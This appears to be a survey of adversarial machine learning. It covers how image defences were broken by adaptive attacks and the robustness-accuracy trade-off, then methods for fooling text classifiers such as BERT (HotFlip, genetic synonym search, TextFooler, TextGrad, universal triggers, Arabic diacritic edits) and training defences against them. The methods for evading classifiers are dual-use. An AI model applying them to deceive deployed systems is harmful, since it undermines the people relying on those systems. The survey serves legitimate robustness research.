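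Carlini and Wagner chose the objective function f after comparing seven candidates. The best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, and the standard classification loss, which earlier attackers had mostly used, was among the poorest. The new attack succeeded on every image tried against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a randomly chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average ℓ2 change from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still less than the change from taking one colour value from zero to full brightness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) recounts how the same attack later bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

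### Nine defences and seven failures

Distillation turned out to be one case of a common problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors had claimed white-box robustness for all nine without proving it, although one, a detector, was not meant as a defence. Seven relied on blocking the attacker's gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defenders had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six, 5% for another and 9% for the last, leaving out any adversarial training that the inventors had added. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

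The blocked gradients came from three kinds of design. Some defenders added a preprocessing step that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with a row of six ones and four zeros. Athalye and colleagues ran the actual encoding to get the network's output, but calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Their attack reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

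Other defenders added randomness, such as resizing and padding each picture randomly, so that a gradient computed for one draw misled the attacker about the next. The original tests of that defence used small sets of fixed patterns, and an attack over many patterns was dismissed as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The remaining designs passed the picture through a long clean-up computation in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attackers avoided following the gradient through that computation.

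They also listed warning signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, although an iterative attacker has the wider search.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient searches miss.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

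Thermometer encoding showed a warning sign before anyone broke it. In the original tests, examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which had full access to the model, reduced it only to 80%.

PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on blocked gradients. The other, a related method that needs less computation because it uses mostly one-step examples, had an accuracy of about 15% at roughly half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, in line with its inventors' modest claims. PGD training kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% its inventors had measured, so their stated accuracy was sound even though the attacks still succeeded on about half the pictures. PGD training adds nothing to the network that could break a gradient, and its training examples come from the same kind of search that a tester would use. Mądry and colleagues had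 also run checks for all five warning signs. Athalye and colleagues added that PGD training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of changes.

Most researchers learned from this work that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. A fixed set of attacks, such as the AutoAttack suite that became the common test in 2020, makes results comparable but does not replace an attack designed for the specific defence. The attacker has the easier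 job because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

### Defences with proofs

Certified defences avoid that problem by proving that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. In certified training, the developer replaces the network's non-linear parts with simpler constraints that contain every output they could produce, calculates an upper limit on the inner maximum, and trains the network to lower it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) object in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this work ignored performance on clean inputs. Randomised smoothing, which works with larger networks, classifies many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability p above one half, no change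 with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can displace it, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58, a third of the ℓ2 change from moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. The guarantee applies to one picture and one radius, and has a small chance of error because the developer estimates p by sampling. It does not show that the original answer was right, and it gives no protection against rotations or other changes that exceed the radius.

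### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Goodfellow and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with the wide network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the effect depends on the amount of training data. With few examples, especially on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy by acting as extra data. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually the network trained without it was more accurate.

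"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" argues that adversarial training's loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs can be unavoidable, using a made-up task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

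With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of their average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

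Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ here is an error rate, its robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. This limit arises because x₁ is misleading on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs must get at least four-fifths of those right, which means relying on the weak features when they disagree with x₁. The attack creates exactly this disagreement on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is correct, and the classifier relies on the weak features there too. More training data would not help, because the conflict is part of the task.

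### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to control the balance. They split the robust error, which is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R_nat is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. R_bdy is the share that it gets right, but that lie close enough to the boundary between labels for an allowed change to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the notation that later researchers commonly use, and which appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the objective is

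$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L_\theta(x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, p_θ(x) is the network's list of label probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ. A few steps of PGD search for the change to the input that makes the two lists differ most. Because this term does not use the correct label, it rewards the network for giving the same answer before and after the attack, even when that answer is wrong. A larger β gives more weight to consistency and less to clean accuracy. Plain PGD training has neither this setting nor a clean term.

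Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with about 47% for the best of the defences that Athalye and colleagues had examined. An entry based on TRADES won a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 that drew roughly 2,000 submissions. It beat the runner-up by 11.41% in the average ℓ2 change that attackers needed. This result is better evidence than the 57% figure, which comes from attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves.

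### Whether the loss is inevitable

TRADES makes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable, but it does not settle whether the trade-off is necessary. To support the idea that it is, Zhang and colleagues use another made-up task, in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move any input by ε can always push it into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

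This example is weak because the attacker's change alters the correct answer, which a sensible budget is supposed to prevent. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has a similar feature. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would under the other label, so the best classifier for clean data would be right to choose that label. If any two inputs with different labels were instead more than 2ε apart, a classifier could give every point within ε of an input that input's label, and it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Photographs of cats and dogs almost certainly differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel, so the theorems do not show that accuracy has to fall for photographs. They also do not show that training on a limited number of photographs will find a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

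Tsipras and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that people seem to be both accurate and robust, but note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that relies on those patterns will lose some accuracy if adversarial training stops it from using them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, offers some support for this. The more accurate classifiers were fooled by smaller changes, and on the fitted curve the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a classifier falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the classifiers also differed in design, so the correlation cannot show that higher accuracy caused the weakness.

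One practical way to recover the accuracy a robust network loses is to give it more training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* adds unlabelled inputs and has an ordinary network, which is more accurate, label them. The robust network then learns to match those labels both before and after the inputs are attacked. Opinion on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness has not settled. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) still describes it as typical, while *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that classifiers can escape it by relying on features that cause the label. That argument deals with changes in the environment where a system operates, and it may not apply to an attacker who can alter pixels by a limited amount.

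### Fragile features that predict the label

The disagreement depends on whether the fragile patterns in real pictures are genuinely useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, say that they are. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and with labels of +1 and −1 they distinguish two properties:

$$\text{useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

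A useful feature correlates with the label on average, and a robustly useful feature still does after the worst allowed change to the input. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any useful feature, including those an attacker can reverse. On this account, an adversarial example works by reversing features that do predict the label. Separate networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

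Their main experiment trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled to a person. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, say a dog, and chose another label, say "cat". They then made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still reached good accuracy on the original test set. It could not have learned what a cat looks like from anything visible in the training pictures, so it must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also held for real cats.

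In a second experiment, they built a training set that kept only the features used by a PGD-trained network. To replace each original picture, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the PGD-trained network's inner layer responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these new pictures, without any attack, produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the PGD-trained one produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore comes at least partly from the data, not only from the training method.

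*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes these results to mean that fragile features are useful for prediction but not perceived by people, and do not result from overfitting. In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network without using predictive features, so a new network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample and say that their findings do not exclude other causes. They claim only that when useful but fragile features exist, a network will rely on them unless training discourages it.

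## How adversarial text is generated, 2016 to 2026

Because text is discrete and readers can see any change to it, an attacker has to choose a few words to change and find replacements that readers will accept. The small gradient steps of FGSM and PGD give little direct help with this. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, say that text researchers mostly turned to edits meant to keep the meaning, such as typos, synonyms, and translating a sentence into another language and back.

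In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tried to fool a classifier by replacing as few words as possible. According to Alzantot and Sharma, Papernot's group ignored meaning and grammar and produced incoherent sentences. Later attackers restricted which edits they would accept. Researchers usually compare attacks by success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attacker finds an acceptable version that the classifier gets wrong. This rate depends as much on the restrictions as on the method used to search for edits.

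### Character edits and HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text. Their target was a network that reads one character at a time, with each character stored as a row of zeros and a single 1 in the position for that letter. Changing the letter a to b moves the 1 from one position to another. The gradient gives a slope for every position, including those that hold a zero, so the attacker can estimate how much the swap would raise the loss L:

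$$\text{estimated rise} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here i is the position in the text, and the superscripts index the new and old letters. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, which an attacker without the gradient would have to test one by one.

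The estimate can be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap changes values between 0 and 1. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each swap. It also uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. They also rejected any edit that produced a word in the model's vocabulary, since such an edit is more likely to change the meaning.

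The HotFlip attack fooled a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. In one story about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered text. When a network builds its representation of a word from the characters, one edit can move that representation far from the original. For example, when "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest word was "moral".

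Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words, which needed stricter rules. A word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and the attacker could not replace common function words or merely change a word's ending. Under these rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the movie reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models. Other researchers soon reported success rates above 90%, but they used looser rules.

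### Synonyms and genetic search

Alzantot and Sharma assumed a black-box attacker who can submit texts and see the classifier's confidence in each label. Their attack makes one word substitution at a time:

1. Pick a word at random, skipping articles and prepositions and favouring words with many close neighbours.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, and drop any that are too far away.
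3. Keep the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the surrounding words.
4. Insert the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

To avoid swapping a word for its opposite, they used embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, a technique called counter-fitting.

A genetic algorithm then combines the substitutions. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one substitution. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the best copy and creates the rest of the next generation from pairs of parents, where more successful copies are more likely to be chosen. Each word in a child comes from one of its two parents, picked at random for that word, and the child then receives one new substitution. The search stops after 20 generations, and the attacker may change at most 20% of the words in a movie review.

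The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one negative review it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, and the classifier labeled the result positive. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Those sentences averaged only nine words, which left the attacker fewer options. Twenty volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

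### Greedy search and what it misses

If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay as it is or be replaced by one of ten acceptable synonyms, there are 11²⁰ possible sentences, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years.

A greedy search needs far fewer queries. The attacker deletes each of the 20 words in turn and ranks them by how far the classifier's confidence drops, which takes 20 queries. Starting with the most important word, the attacker then tries each word's ten synonyms and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. This takes at most another 200 queries, for a total of 220, and fewer if the label changes early.

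The search saves work by never revisiting an earlier choice. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that the review "a tedious film with a weak ending" is negative, and each of two words has two synonyms. The table gives its confidence, in percent, for every combination.

| | "weak" | "feeble" | "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" | 90 | 85 | 88 |
| "dull" | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| "tiresome" | 80 | 75 | 40 |

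A greedy attacker who starts with "tedious" replaces it with "dull", which lowers the confidence to 70%. The best replacement for the other word is then "feeble", and the search ends at 60% with the label unchanged. "Tiresome" and "poor" together would have changed the label, but the attacker had already discarded "tiresome". A genetic search may keep a copy containing "tiresome" for several generations and later combine it with "poor".

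TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is the best-known greedy attack of this kind. It takes its synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and uses a second network, a sentence encoder, to check that the whole sentence stays similar. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers adapt to tasks such as classification. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT classifiers on five datasets and measured success rates between 85% and 95%.

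The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but the two attacks also had different constraints. TextFooler required a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between word embeddings, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues used their own library, *TextAttack* (2020), which builds an attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a way of altering the text, a list of constraints and a search method.

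| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's own | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Under the same constraints, the genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse substitutions. Greedy search had a success rate at most four percentage points lower and used more than 97% fewer queries. Alzantot and Sharma had found a much larger gap, with 52% for their greedy baseline and 97% for the genetic search, but their baseline picked words at random instead of ranking them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes another black-box genetic search.

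### Replacements from a language model

Synonym lists ignore context. "Flick" can replace "film" in a review but not in "a film of oil". BERT-Attack, published by Linyang Li and colleagues in 2020, uses BERT to propose replacements. BERT was trained to predict missing words from the words around them, so it can list likely words for each position.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) explains that BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when it uses a language model to generate replacement words. This lets one pass cover the whole sentence, and the suggestions are closer in meaning than if the word were masked. A greedy search then chooses among up to 48 candidates for each word. In the paper's tests on short movie reviews, BERT-Attack fooled a BERT classifier 86.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler. However, a word can fit the context without keeping the original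 meaning. For example, a language model may well propose either "good" or "bad" to complete "the acting was ___".

Hou and colleagues themselves returned to gradients. Their attack, TextGrad, is a white-box version of PGD for text, and it handles the two choices, where to edit and what to insert, together:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = (1-z)\circ x + z\circ \hat{s}, \qquad z\in\{0,1\}^{L}, \quad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

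Here x is a text of L words or word pieces, ŝ holds the replacement chosen for each position, and ∘ means multiplication position by position. The replacement is used where zᵢ is 1 and the original is kept where zᵢ is 0, with at most k changes allowed. Gradient steps cannot adjust a variable that must be either 0 or 1, so TextGrad lets each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and treats the choice of replacement the same way. It samples sentences using these values as probabilities, measures the loss on them, and uses the gradient to adjust the values. A further term favours sentences that a language model scores as fluent.

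TextGrad's success rate on the same reviews was 93.5%, and its examples transferred better to other models. Of its attempts built against BERT, 64.9% succeeded on RoBERTa, a related model, compared with 37.8% of TextFooler's. But when Hou and colleagues asked people to read the altered reviews, the answers cast doubt on what a success rate means.

### Text that no longer means the same thing

Morris and colleagues examined whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met their own requirements, which were to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid arousing suspicion. People compared the original and altered texts side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half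 of TextFooler's texts had more grammatical errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The new constraints required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell to between 5% and 15%. The word threshold had the largest effect, and removing only that threshold brought the rate back to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

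A threshold strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones, so the results under such a threshold do not show that most of TextFooler's original successes were invalid. A text can also lose some of its meaning and keep its correct label. A review that calls a film "boring" instead of "badly acted" makes a different complaint but is still negative. When a substitution changes a sentiment classifier's prediction, the new prediction is an error only if the sentiment has stayed the same, so asking people to label the text is a more direct test.

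In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label over 3,000 reviews, some original and others altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They also judged whether a computer had altered each text. The table shows seven of the attacks, grouped by where they get their replacements.

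| Attack | Source of replacements | Expected label | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Dictionary of word meanings | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| PWWS | Dictionary of synonyms | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | Embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
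| Original texts | None | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers labeled BAE's and CLARE's texts only slightly more accurately than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Their accuracy on texts from TextFooler and the faster genetic attack did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals, which suggests that Morris and colleagues' stricter rules would have rejected many examples whose labels were correct. Even so, people gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

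Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no link between the number of words changed and the share of texts that kept their label, so limiting the number of changed words does not preserve the label the way a small ε does for images. Their texts were all English reviews of at most 50 words, and longer or more formal texts may behave differently.

The check by Hou and colleagues was smaller and its result worse. Four people labelled 100 TextGrad examples, and on average they gave only 43.5% the original label. BAE did slightly worse, at 39.75%. Later researchers quote the remaining 56.5% for TextGrad as the share of attacks that changed the meaning, but it is the share that annotators labelled differently from the original. Hou and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary. It used only reviews on which both attacks had fooled the classifier, and the annotators saw only the altered versions,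 so it doesn't show how often they would have disagreed with the labels of the originals.

Other researchers have reported much better results for their own attacks. In *SemAttack* (2022), which compared 50 altered and 50 clean English reviews, people labelled 93.9% of the altered reviews correctly, about two points below their score on the clean ones. The volunteers in Alzantot and Sharma's study were similarly accurate, but Morris and colleagues' raters gave the genetic attack a low score for preserving meaning. Raters answered different questions in these tests, and the results clearly also depend on the choice of attack, so no single figure describes adversarial text in general.

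Edits that change a text's true label inflate an attack's measured success rate. Suppose an attacker edits a positive review until the classifier calls it negative, and readers now call it negative too. The classifier is right, but its answer counts as an error because the test still uses the old label. If the 100 examples that Hou and colleagues checked were typical, TextGrad's 93.5% success rate would fall to about 41% once the invalid examples were removed. Invalid examples can also push measured robust accuracy below its true value, so for text, unlike for images, the measured figure is not an upper limit on the true one.

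Attacks that change a text's meaning also put wrong labels into adversarial training data. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues disagreed with the original label on 28% of altered texts and 11% of originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points of disagreement. Stricter constraints filter out many of the mislabeled texts but leave fewer examples to train on. From the same 9,595 reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and its stricter version produced 825.

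Word swaps often change a text's meaning, which has led some researchers back to character edits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses character edits in its work on CLIP for this reason. In some tests it also forbids edits that create a new English word, much as *HotFlip* did. This rule would allow changing "available" to "availble" but not "now" to "not".

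### Paraphrases, added phrases and Arabic

A language model can also rewrite a whole sentence. Researchers had used translation systems to build adversarial paraphrases by 2018, and Morris and colleagues expected better paraphrasing models to allow attacks that do more than substitute synonyms. A paraphrase may change nearly every word, so edit distance is no longer a useful limit, and the attacker relies entirely on a judgement that the meaning is unchanged.

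Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, paraphrased social-media posts with an Arabic summarising model and tested five sentiment classifiers on the same paraphrases, which were not tailored to any of them. Accuracy fell from 87–99% to 11–28%. If two labels were equally common, a classifier that ignored the text would still score about 50%, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain such low scores. The paraphrases may have lost or reversed the sentiment, since a summary can easily leave out the phrase that carried the opinion. Alternatively, the test set may have contained far more of one label.

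Alajmi and colleagues give two automatic similarity scores as evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The scores averaged 39% and 61%. Morris and colleagues set a threshold of 0.98 with the help of human judges, which would be about 94% on the scale of the score that averaged 61%. The comparison is rough because the languages and texts differ, but the gap is large enough that people need to check these paraphrases before anyone treats them as adversarial examples.

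The same study shows how much an attack can depend on the script. Arabic can mark short vowels with small signs called diacritics, but writers normally leave most of them out. Adding diacritics cut the accuracy of AraBERT, a leading Arabic model, from 94% to 2%. The accuracy of MARBERT, whose training data included tweets in many dialects, fell only from 99% to 94%. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones, often differing by a single dot, reduced AraBERT's accuracy to zero. Tests on English would not have revealed the weakness to diacritics. HotFlip's rule against forming existing words is also hard to apply to Arabic, because the same letters can spell several words that differ only in their diacritics.

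In *SemAttack*, people labelled altered Chinese news texts almost as accurately as clean ones (93.7% against 94.0%), while a BERT classifier got all the altered texts wrong. The task was to identify each story's topic, and changing a few words probably obscures topic less than sentiment.

Another kind of attack adds one fixed phrase, called a universal trigger, to the start of any input. Early triggers were nonsense, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and easy to spot. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for natural ones by allowing only common grammatical patterns and penalising phrases to which a language model assigns low probability. The best reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive movie reviews from 91% to 4%. One of the phrases they found was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a reader might reasonably doubt that a favourable review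 beginning with those words is still favourable. Adding just "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 38%, so part of the effect comes from the classifier responding to negative words, as it was trained to do.

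## How text classifiers are trained against altered text, 2016 to 2026

The inner problem of adversarial training is harder for text than for images, because a search over word swaps can take thousands of queries and some of the texts it finds no longer fit their original label. To get around this, researchers have moved the embeddings instead of the words, used word-swap attacks that need less compute, trained on a whole region of embedding space that contains every allowed synonym, or paid people to write the attacks.

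These experiments repeatedly use two datasets, IMDB and SNLI. IMDB contains 50,000 labelled film reviews averaging 239 words, half of them for training. SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

### Moving the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, left the words alone and took one gradient step in embedding space:

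$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_{s} L_\theta(s,y)$$

Here s is the text's word embeddings joined into one vector, and r is a change to s with an ℓ2 norm of ε. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at s + r. A network could make the attack ineffective by learning embeddings so large that a change of size ε is negligible, so the researchers normalised every embedding coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

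They also tried a variant called virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that most alters the network's own prediction, much as TRADES later did for images. It needs no correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. The attack takes little computation. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) report in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that the extra gradient requires no more than two forward and backward passes through the network.

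On IMDB, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and the virtual version, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%. Randomly changing the embeddings of the labelled reviews lowered it only to 7.20%. Adversarial training also improved the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" before the training and the 19th-closest afterwards. But the virtual version raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1% on a smaller set of one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, perhaps because the loss on millions of unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on a few thousand short labelled ones.

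These error rates are for unaltered text. Miyato and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defence, because an altered embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

Words lie far apart in the embedding space compared with the perturbations used in training. In the IMDB experiment, each embedding had 256 coordinates with a variance of one, so two words picked at random from the reviews are about √(2 × 256), or 23, apart. A limit of ε = 5 on the total perturbation to a review worked well. Spread evenly over 239 words, a perturbation of that size moves each word by about 0.3. Even if it were applied to a single word, it would cover less than a quarter of the distance between two random words. The network therefore learns to give stable answers very close to the original words, but this doesn't guarantee the same answer for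 a synonym much further away.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, replaced the single step with several steps of PGD on the embeddings. The backward pass that gives the attack its gradient also gives the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training makes no use of the weight gradient until the search is over. FreeLB collects it at every step and updates the weights once, using the average:

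$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L_\theta(s+\delta_t,\,y)\Big]$$

Each δₜ is the change the search has reached after t steps. With K = 3, one update takes three forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's largest gain was on a small collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1%, while its score on one paraphrase task fell by about a point. Zhu and colleagues contrast these results with those of image classifiers, which can lose 10 points or more of clean accuracy. The size of the changes made to the training inputs probably explains part of the difference. When other researchers later set the limit on embedding changes to maximize robustness instead of clean accuracy,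 an IMDB classifier's clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6%.

The attacker used by Zhu and colleagues can make changes that no text edit can, but it cannot reproduce real word substitutions, because the small ball it searches around each text does not contain the substitutes' embeddings. Their description of it as "strictly stronger" than an attacker who edits text is therefore incorrect. They measured robustness only in embedding space. Wang and colleagues tested BERT against real word-swap attacks on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. TextFooler cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 6.3%. Under the same attack, a classifier trained with FreeLB kept 10.8% accuracy, and one trained with PGD on the embeddings kept 12.6%. FreeLB helped more on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 25.3% to 44.4%.

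### Training on real word swaps

A developer who wants to resist edited text can train on edited text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, observe that most earlier researchers had tried this only briefly, to show that a classifier could learn to resist the attack it was trained on. Their method, A2T, adds the loss on an altered text to the loss on the original, with equal weight:

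$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_\theta(x,y)+L_\theta(A_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

A(x) is a real text in which an attack has swapped words for synonyms. TextFooler ranks the words by importance by running the network once per word, while A2T ranks them all from a single gradient. A2T also uses a smaller network to check the meaning of the sentence. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and TextFooler took 17,268.

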